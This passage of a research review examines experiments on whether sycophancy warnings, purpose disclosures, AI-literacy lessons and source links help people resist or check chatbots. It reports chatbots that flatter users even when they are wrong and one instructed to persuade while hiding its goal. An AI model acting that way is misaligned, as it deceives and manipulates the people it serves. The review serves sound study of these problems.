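| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
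| Intent to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI banner had no measurable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but had no statistically significant effect on how much they felt they were in the right or whether they meant to make amends.

#### How small an effect the study can rule out

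A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a warning had no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues therefore decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. If a banner increased people's intent to repair by that small amount, a randomly chosen person who saw it would have a stronger intent than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time.

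Under their rule, they could conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if its whole confidence interval fell short of a 0.15 improvement. For intent to repair, where an increase is an improvement, the upper limits of the intervals are 0.14 for the AI banner, 0.17 for the sycophancy banner and 0.09 for the impact banner. The AI and impact banners therefore meet the rule, and the sycophancy banner narrowly misses it.

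The hope was that warnings would reduce people's belief in being right. The intervals extend to −0.15, −0.19 and −0.20, so none rules out a meaningful effect, although the AI banner is borderline. The paper's title is too strong for this outcome, because a warning might have made people slightly less sure they were right, by an amount the researchers had said would matter.

The contrast between perceptions and influence is also less sharp than the title suggests. The impact banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by nearly as much, 0.09, though only the first effect is statistically significant. The published p-values for its effects on perceptions are around 0.01, but an effect of 0.11 with about 650 people per group should give a value near 0.05. The contrast is clearer for intent to repair.

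The experiment didn't include a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic, so it doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed. It also didn't assess who was right in the conflicts. Participants whose friend really was at fault had good reason to stay confident, so the results can't show whether a warning helped people tell when to trust the chatbot. Researchers could test this by recruiting people whose conflicts outsiders had already judged and checking whether a warning lowered confidence more among those in the wrong.

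Results may be similar in politics. According to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

### Why people might stay convinced

One possible reason is that flattery works by making people feel understood. The warnings gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot, but people who saw them felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner (the differences were at most 0.07 standard deviations).

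*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that feeling understood matters. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those given the sycophantic chatbot than among those given the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, and feeling more certain didn't explain it.

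In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A warning about objectivity may therefore matter little to someone who chose the sycophantic chatbot for other reasons.

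But these results are about whom people want to talk to, and they don't explain why people think they were right. The researchers also didn't assign people to feel understood, so something else about the conversations could account for both that feeling and the preference. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, making a chatbot's tone warmer had no detectable effect on how right people felt. Feeling understood may depend more on agreement than on warmth, but nobody has shown that feeling understood makes people think they were right.

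#### "It flatters other people"

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also believe the warning but think they earned the praise they received. They cite research on the "third-person effect", in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Someone who is sure she is right can easily dismiss the banner's phrase "even when you are wrong".

They did not test the idea. A simple test would be to ask people how often the chatbot flatters users in general and whether it had flattered them personally. If the explanation is right, warnings should increase people's estimates of how often it flatters users much more than their reports of being flattered themselves.

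In a published reply to a critic, Cheng and colleagues report that sycophancy had more effect on participants who saw the AI as more objective (quoted on Simanaitis's blog, 2026). That seems to imply that a warning should help by making the chatbot look less objective.

However, the warnings lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. Suppose lowering perceived objectivity by one standard deviation reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a fairly strong link. The warnings would then reduce that belief by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.3), too little for an experiment of this size to detect. So perceived objectivity could matter a good deal even if the warnings appeared to do nothing.

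#### Flattery that people see through

Flattery may also work on people who know its purpose. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta studied compliments from marketers with an obvious ulterior motive. People consciously discounted the compliments, but their favorable first reaction persisted alongside the more skeptical one and influenced them more. This is discouraging for incentive theories, because correctly identifying the motive didn't stop the flattery from working.

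The shopping research applies only loosely to chatbots. Chan and Sengupta studied what people thought of the flatterer, such as a store. The equivalent in the banner experiment is people's opinion of the chatbot, which the warnings did change. The shopping research didn't measure whether flattery changed people's minds about a quarrel. People's considered opinion of the chatbot may have fallen while a warmer first reaction remained, but the banner experiment used ordinary questionnaires, which would not reveal that.

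Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also mention that a warning could give people a false sense of understanding the system, which would make them rely on it more. If so, people who saw a warning should have felt more in the right, but if anything they felt slightly less so.

#### The missing side of the story

A simpler explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's agreement but doesn't give them another view of the conflict. In an exploratory analysis in their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely than other answers to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Someone who reads the warning and discounts everything the chatbot said still hasn't heard that perspective.

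Under Bayes' rule, a warning about flattery should also have only a limited effect. A person who discounts empty agreement should return to what she believed before the conversation, but she has no reason to become less confident than that. Most people probably enter such a conversation thinking they were mostly in the right, and a perfectly effective warning would leave them thinking so.

Part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found between their two chatbots may have come from the non-affirming one making people reconsider, which a warning can't do. A further experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, with 1,099 people, also suggests this. After one conversation, people who used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used a neutral one. If an affirming chatbot mostly leaves people's views unchanged,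 a warning has little influence to counteract.

The explanation also has limits, because agreement can change people's views. Rathje and colleagues found that conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. PsyPost describes a version of their experiment with 1,183 people in which some chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's side and others only validated the participant. The difference matters for warnings because people can ignore a compliment but may find it harder to ignore a true fact that the chatbot chose because it supports their view.

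### A disclosure that did reduce influence

Telling people that a chatbot is meant to change their minds can reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

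| What participants saw | Average increase in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label again made no difference. The evidence is firmer than in the banner experiment because it rules out an effect larger than 3.7 points (0.15 standard deviations) in either direction. Of the people who got the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew what it said. Even without a label, 98% to 99% said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

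The fuller disclosure told people which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. This cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't get noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so the drop in influence wasn't just due to people leaving early.

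Several differences could explain why this disclosure worked better than the sycophancy banners. It described what this chatbot had been instructed to do, while the banners described what it "may" do. It also exposed an attempt to hide something. Perhaps most importantly, people were resisting someone else's opinion, which is easier than doubting an opinion they already hold, as a sycophancy warning requires.

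An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the flattering chatbot's real instructions to people in a conflict. People who read "It has been told to treat whatever you did as justified" would have much less reason to think they had earned its approval. In ordinary use, though, a company might have no such instruction to disclose, because a chatbot can learn from ratings to agree with users without being told to.

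Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured persuasion rather than accuracy. A persuasive chatbot can use true facts, so people who learned its purpose may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. The researchers also point out that governments with useful information to share could lose some persuasive power if they disclosed their aims. People who saw the full disclosure supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

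### Tasks with an expert answer

Conflicts and policy questions seldom have an answer that everyone accepts, so these experiments can't show whether warnings help people reject wrong advice and keep right advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) came closer to testing this by using a series of imaginary survival situations in which experts had already ranked the options by importance. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked the same options, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one.

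In the discussions, the chatbot passed some of people's mistakes back to them, so those who started with worse rankings tended to get worse advice. For each additional item that didn't belong in a participant's ranking, the chatbot's advice included about 0.25 more wrong items on average.

Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then received general tips on writing prompts. The other learned more about sycophancy and got five strategies, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism, and asking for evidence. Unlike a banner, these strategies aim to change the chatbot's answer.

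After people received the sycophancy training, the chatbot's odds of repeating a person's wrong item in the same position were about a quarter of those with the general tips (odds ratio 0.26, 95% CI 0.09 to 0.73). But wrong items still appeared in the advice about as often as before, and people's final rankings did not improve detectably.

With 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The group that got the sycophancy training started with more of this mirroring, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal. Because everyone had heard about sycophancy, the comparison doesn't show what a warning does by itself.

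Koyuturk and colleagues add that the chatbot may repeat a user's items even without a tendency to please, because words already in a conversation can become more likely to appear in the next answer. A user who explains the repetition only by what the chatbot is optimized for would miss this cause, but leaving their guess out of the prompt should help with either cause.

Learning the right answer seems to help people more than learning about flattery, at least when the problem is an unreliable assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave people feedback over four introductory questions and measured how often an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them. The rate rose from 80% to 95% for a helpful assistant and fell from 56% to 35% for an unhelpful one, widening the gap from 24 to 60 points. This is a change in the right direction, although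 it compares two assistants rather than one assistant's right and wrong answers.

People improved, but on the final question the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61% of those it disagreed with. They learned to trust it less and recognized that it was unreliable, but they didn't work out why. They gave similar ratings to the idea that it was mistaken and the idea that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

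### What disclosure laws can achieve

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise believe it was human. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

Rules that require chatbots to be labeled can protect people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. The experiments don't test that benefit, because almost all participants knew they were talking to a chatbot or could have guessed it from the task. There is strong evidence that the label changes little for users who already know. Lawmakers who want people to resist flattery will need to require something else.

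The banner experiment gives little reason to expect much from a law requiring companies to warn users about sycophancy. People might use the chatbot somewhat less, since the warnings made them less willing to return. That could be worthwhile, but it would also keep some people from getting useful answers. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection, for instance if a company pointed to its banner instead of making its chatbot more candid.

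The more informative disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment would suit chatbots that a campaign or seller has instructed to persuade. The researchers point to the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to identify the sponsor, as a model. But an organization could lie about its chatbot's purpose, so they argue that regulators should make the disclosure binding and open to audit.

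Other proposals would change the product or the company. Georgetown Law (2025) lists options such as recalling a chatbot whose maker can't stop dangerous sycophancy, separating safety decisions from revenue decisions, and making particular executives responsible for the problem. These wouldn't depend on users noticing a warning and knowing how to respond.

Changing the chatbot may affect people in ways that the banners didn't. In Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions, people who talked to a version instructed to put accuracy first were more likely to become less confident in their opinions than people who talked to the ordinary version. Their opinions may not have become more accurate, but that version gave them objections to consider, which a banner can't.

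All the banner results come from single conversations. With daily use, people might stop noticing a warning, or they might start to recognize the behavior it describes. SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, but none of the experiments tested minors or repeated reminders. Long use could also make flattery more appealing. In the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, which showed no warnings, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over time, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

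## Experiments that teach people how the model works

A lesson has room to explain how a chatbot produces answers and why some are wrong, whereas a warning banner only has room for a short warning, such as that the chatbot flatters. Lessons that teach people that a chatbot predicts words are meant to help them see why a fluent answer can be false, and to get them to check it. Two experiments that taught people with a video or a text found no such benefit, and in both, the people who got the fuller explanation did worse on at least one measure. A workshop in which pupils practiced questioning a chatbot's answers had better results, but the study's design was weaker.

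### A fuller explanation and more errors

Rismani and colleagues had 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants use one to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever participants pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter. They could also type instructions, such as "use positive language". The researchers had the assistant put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions, so people choosing at random would have picked a flawed one 40% of the time.

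Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model generates a batch of likely continuations and the assistant filters them before showing any. A quiz confirmed that people who saw the longer video understood this better.

The researchers expected people who saw the longer video to steer the assistant more and submit letters with fewer errors. Instead, their letters contained more errors for their length, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly (d = 0.67). This means that a randomly chosen letter from the longer-video group would have more errors for its length than one from the other group about 68% of the time. They also accepted a larger number of flawed suggestions for the length of their letters.

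The two groups didn't differ detectably in how they controlled the assistant. They asked for suggestions about equally often, accepted and edited them to a similar extent, gave a similar number of instructions and wrote a similar share of the text themselves. The researchers also found no difference in the letters' relevance, clarity or tone. Most participants noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so the extra errors probably didn't happen because people failed to realize the assistant could be wrong.

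Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, leading people to trust it too much. People who saw the longer video did find the assistant easier to use (d = 0.60), although the difference missed the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing several ratings. Viewers may also have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to the spelling. Or the word "filter" may have misled them. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have thought it removed bad suggestions.

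The evidence that the explanation did harm is weaker than the effect size suggests. A pilot with eight people found the opposite, with 11% of accepted suggestions flawed after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. Eight people are too few to show much, but the researchers used this large difference to choose the sample size for the main experiment, which was therefore too small to measure a modest effect reliably.

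The groups also differed in language. Two thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the longer one. People writing in a second language may make more mistakes of their own and miss more of the planted ones. The researchers found no significant effect of language on how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but a sample of 48 could easily be too small to detect one. The paper's main results don't include a check of whether language affected errors in the finished letters.

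The statistics raise two more concerns. The researchers reported a one-sided test for the errors in the letters, which looks for a difference in only one direction, although the result went against their prediction. A two-sided test based on their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the difference is still significant. The analyses of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for running several. One was significant, but the one closest to measuring whether people could tell good suggestions from flawed ones, which compared the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed, was not (p = 0.084). The experiment gives little reason to expect that explaining how an assistant works will make people catch more of its mistakes, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation makes them catch fewer.

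### Reading about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school on a harder kind of judgment than noticing a spelling mistake, which doesn't require knowing anything about language models. Seventeen read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next word, with screenshots of its mistakes and tips on using it. The lesson added about three and a half minutes of reading.

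The students then worked on eight math puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of an answer that ChatGPT had given, and half of these answers were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others. Puppart and Aru published both error rates, so the discrimination test can be applied:

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
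| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Appropriate decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Discrimination | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The students who read the lesson rejected more of both the right and the wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers, so they made fewer appropriate decisions.

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 36 students. The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 33 points. The interval for over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the lesson could have reduced over-reliance a great deal or increased it. The drop in appropriate decisions could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which should have favored the lesson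 because it removed hasty readers from only one group.

The lesson's content may explain why it made students more suspicious but no more discerning. Students learned that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple math and logic problems and that its mistakes are hard to predict. All eight puzzles involved math or logic, so students had as much reason to doubt the right answers as the wrong ones. One tip was to ask the same question several times, which students couldn't do because they had only a screenshot. They could still have checked the reasoning it showed. In one puzzle, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

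Students also often failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, solving the puzzle in only 22 of 69 such cases. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also tended to reject more right ones, so they seem to have been more cautious rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging, according to Puppart and Aru. In 2021 Chiang and Yin found that people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they already know. Chiang and Yin also told people which cases to doubt, while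 the Estonian lesson gave students no way to identify the puzzles ChatGPT had got wrong.

### Practice in questioning answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practiced in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

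Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but did not tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
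| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest improvement was in follow-up questions, a form of oversight. The workshop pupils also distinguished somewhat better between complete and incomplete prompts. Their acceptance rates for the two differed by 23 points, compared with 12.5 points for the other pupils, but this improvement could be due to chance.

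The workshop also seems to have improved pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their judgments depended more on whether the prompt was complete, and the researchers had confirmed that incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers. But to protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, so they couldn't compare each judgment with the answer the pupil had seen.

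Pupils were not randomly assigned to groups, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The groups had similar views on AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so those who took it may have been more diligent than average. The analysis also treated pupils as independent, although whole classes were assigned together. Classmates share teachers and habits, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

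The pupils who did not attend the workshop had no other lesson in its place. Some of the workshop's benefit may therefore have come from two hours with adults who encouraged questions, rather than from learning about chatbots. Still, the practice may have taught pupils something that general suspicion of chatbots would not. Among pupils who did not attend, replacing a complete prompt with their own was associated with worse answers, presumably because they left out something important. There was no such association among those who attended.

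### What the lessons leave out

None of these lessons is known to have explained that people's ratings help shape a chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers this in LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a sentence. They then imitate example answers, including a bad one that leads them to wrongly call New York the capital of the United States. In the last stage, on RLHF, they earn a reward by choosing the answer that a reward model ranks higher.

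The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots and made a decision with imaginary money. The share who donated to a charity was 69% after the tutorial and 76% after the video. The share who paid a manipulative chatbot that had no cause to support was 26% after the tutorial and 32% after the video, and the share who chose a hotel that their chatbot was promoting was 45% after the tutorial and 60% after the video.

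Overall, people who had played the tutorial were less likely to be persuaded (p = 0.045 after adjusting for their backgrounds, or about 0.06 in a simple comparison). But donations to the charity fell about as much as payments to the manipulative chatbot (6.7 and 6.2 points, respectively). So the tutorial seems to have made people slightly harder to persuade in general, rather than better at distinguishing a charity from a scam. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this concern, but also point out that those who gave to the charity gave more after the tutorial, while those who paid the manipulative chatbot paid less. However, only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot.

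The experiment doesn't show what people gained from learning about RLHF. The tutorial also included examples of manipulative dialogue and had players write persuasive messages, so players may have learned to recognize persuasion instead. Even the RLHF stage was about refusing harmful requests and tailoring persuasion to the listener. Its published outline has no task on how raters' preference for answers that agree with them can produce flattery. The experiment also measured whether people were persuaded, but not whether they checked anything.

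According to the published description, Koyuturk and colleagues taught people about sycophancy and how to prompt the chatbot to avoid it. The lesson changed the chatbot's advice but did not detectably improve people's final rankings.

| Lesson | Word prediction | Known failures | Practice in questioning answers | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Yes | Not mentioned | No | No |
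| Puppart and Aru | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clerc and colleagues | How chatbots produce text | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Not mentioned | Sycophancy | Strategies, but no practice during the lesson | Not mentioned |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, among other topics |

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that teaches people specifically that chatbots are trained for approval and then measures whether they check the answers. Unless such a study exists elsewhere, nobody knows whether the mostly correct belief that a chatbot "was trained to please me" makes people check more or rely on chatbots more appropriately.

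It might help more than a lesson on word prediction. A chatbot produces both right and wrong answers by predicting words, so knowing this doesn't help the café owner decide which ones to doubt. If she knows that raters tend to prefer kind assessments, she has more reason to doubt the chatbot's praise for her plan than to doubt its explanation of sales tax. But the lesson wouldn't give her a better assessment of the plan. The banners about sycophancy also gave people similar information, without the explanation, and had no detectable effect on how right they felt they were.

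Researchers could give one group a lesson on word prediction and another an equally long lesson on training for approval. Both groups would then judge a chatbot's right and wrong answers, sometimes after telling it their own opinion. If the approval lesson works, people who received it should check more when the chatbot agrees with an opinion they have given, and accept fewer wrong answers in those cases. They should not reject more of its right answers, or become more suspicious when they haven't given an opinion.

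### Learning by exploring

People can also investigate a chatbot for themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. In 551 conversations, participants mostly tried topics related to their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterward, whether or not they had found any problems.

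People can reasonably trust a chatbot more after searching carefully for problems and finding none. An unsystematic search is a weaker reason for trust, because a person who doesn't know the right answer may not recognize a wrong one. The Reddit user who gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas had a better test because they knew it should object. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people judged the chatbot by how useful and capable it seemed, and took its answers to be deliberate and reasoned. They conclude that people need more guidance to find problems. The French workshop gave pupils some guidance by having them discuss what a poor answer looks like before they tested prompts.

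*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets non-experts explore the inside of a language model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the tool shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, so people can watch a prediction form. They can also move part of that state from one sentence to another. The phrase "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally leads to "Rome", but if a user drags in part of the internal state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris". This shows that the model computes its answer, contrary to the popular theory that it looks answers up.

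The researchers randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a language model's components. Afterward, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.4 out of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to 0.3 in favor of PatchLens, so PatchLens was at best slightly better. But PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also found the session less mentally demanding.

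The experiment had no test beforehand and no group without a tool, so it can't show how much either tool taught people. It also didn't measure whether people relied on chatbots differently afterward. Lincroft and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. In that study, scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including people who had no lesson, which suggests the subject is hard to teach.

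### Does understanding make people overconfident?

A lesson can also leave people thinking that they understand more than they do. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did (3.45 vs. 3.30 on a five-point scale), although they answered fewer questions correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but PatchLens users overrated themselves most on some of the topics that matter most for reliance, such as the difference between a confident answer and a correct one, or between producing an answer and retrieving it.

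The best-known evidence for overconfidence comes from two experiments in Finland with about 500 people, described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Participants worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test and were promised extra pay for judging their own performance accurately. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated by more. Most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and they often just copied in the question and accepted the answer.

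The experiments didn't teach anyone about AI, so they don't show that learning about it causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The finding concerns how people rated their own knowledge, and someone who rates their knowledge generously may well rate their performance generously too. Self-ratings can also be a poor measure of skill. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their use and views of AI were unrelated to their scores on the science problems.

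By contrast, in a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Puppart and Aru, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. This is also only an association, and following a recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake.

The teaching experiments give mixed evidence on whether lessons make people overconfident. After playing LLMimic, people rated themselves as better able to choose tools for programming an AI, which looks like overconfidence because the tutorial didn't teach that. They didn't feel significantly better able to notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions, even though they seem to have become harder to persuade. In the Estonian experiment, the lesson didn't make students more confident in their answers.

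Learning about a model can reduce people's confidence that they understand it. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students explored a model's layers. Some students, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain how the model produces text. One wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work".

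The cover-letter study is therefore the main experimental hint that an explanation can make people trust an assistant too much. Rismani and colleagues offer overtrust only as a possible interpretation. Their participants rated how easy the assistant was to use, which doesn't show whether they overestimated how well they understood it.

The Aalto researchers suggest that a chatbot could ask users to explain their reasoning, so that people discover what they haven't understood while still working on the problem. They don't recommend more technical lessons as the remedy.

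## What gets people to check an answer

Lessons and warnings apply to everything a chatbot writes. A cue attached to a single answer, such as a link to a source, has the advantage that it can give the user something to check and help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments on these cues show how much people can benefit without learning how companies train chatbots.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

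In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 Americans to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth saw an "implicit answer", which argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

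On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also tended to reject more of the correct advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of correct advice. On the jars, none of the interventions improved appropriate reliance.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. That ratio can rise while discrimination, the difference between the two shares, falls. If people go from accepting 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice to accepting 54% and 30%, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.8, but discrimination falls from 30 points to 24. Both rates improved with the disclaimer, so its result doesn't have this problem.

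This result could still be due to chance, because it comes from two questions and the researchers compared three versions of the advice on several measures. People's final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between any version and the plain advice. Overall, they got 36% right before the advice and 46% after it. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

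The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that a search engine couldn't answer. So the experiment measured whether people thought again, not whether they looked anything up. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans saw answers to hard factual questions and could look things up. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The answers came from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, and half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

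| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones, and discrimination starts below zero. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which raised discrimination by 16 points. No warning about flattery or lesson on how models work has produced as clear an improvement.

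Yet when links came without an explanation, people clicked one in only 28% of cases. If clicking explained the whole ten-point drop in agreement with wrong answers, agreement must have fallen by about 36 points in the cases where people clicked. That is possible, because the links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Chatbots in ordinary use sometimes cite worse sources.

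People clicked on sources just as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong, so they evidently couldn't tell which answers needed checking. Looking at a source did help them, though.

Explanations seem to have made people feel less need to check. When wrong answers came without an explanation or links, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, although the answers were just as wrong.

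Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, along with population figures that put its share at about half. People agreed less with the three wrong answers that had such explanations than with the other explained wrong answers. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted these contradictions, and each belonged to a different question, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues did plant contradictions in their experiment on machine, tool and companion videos, and they also found that people agreed less with answers that contained them.

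#### Links that nobody opens

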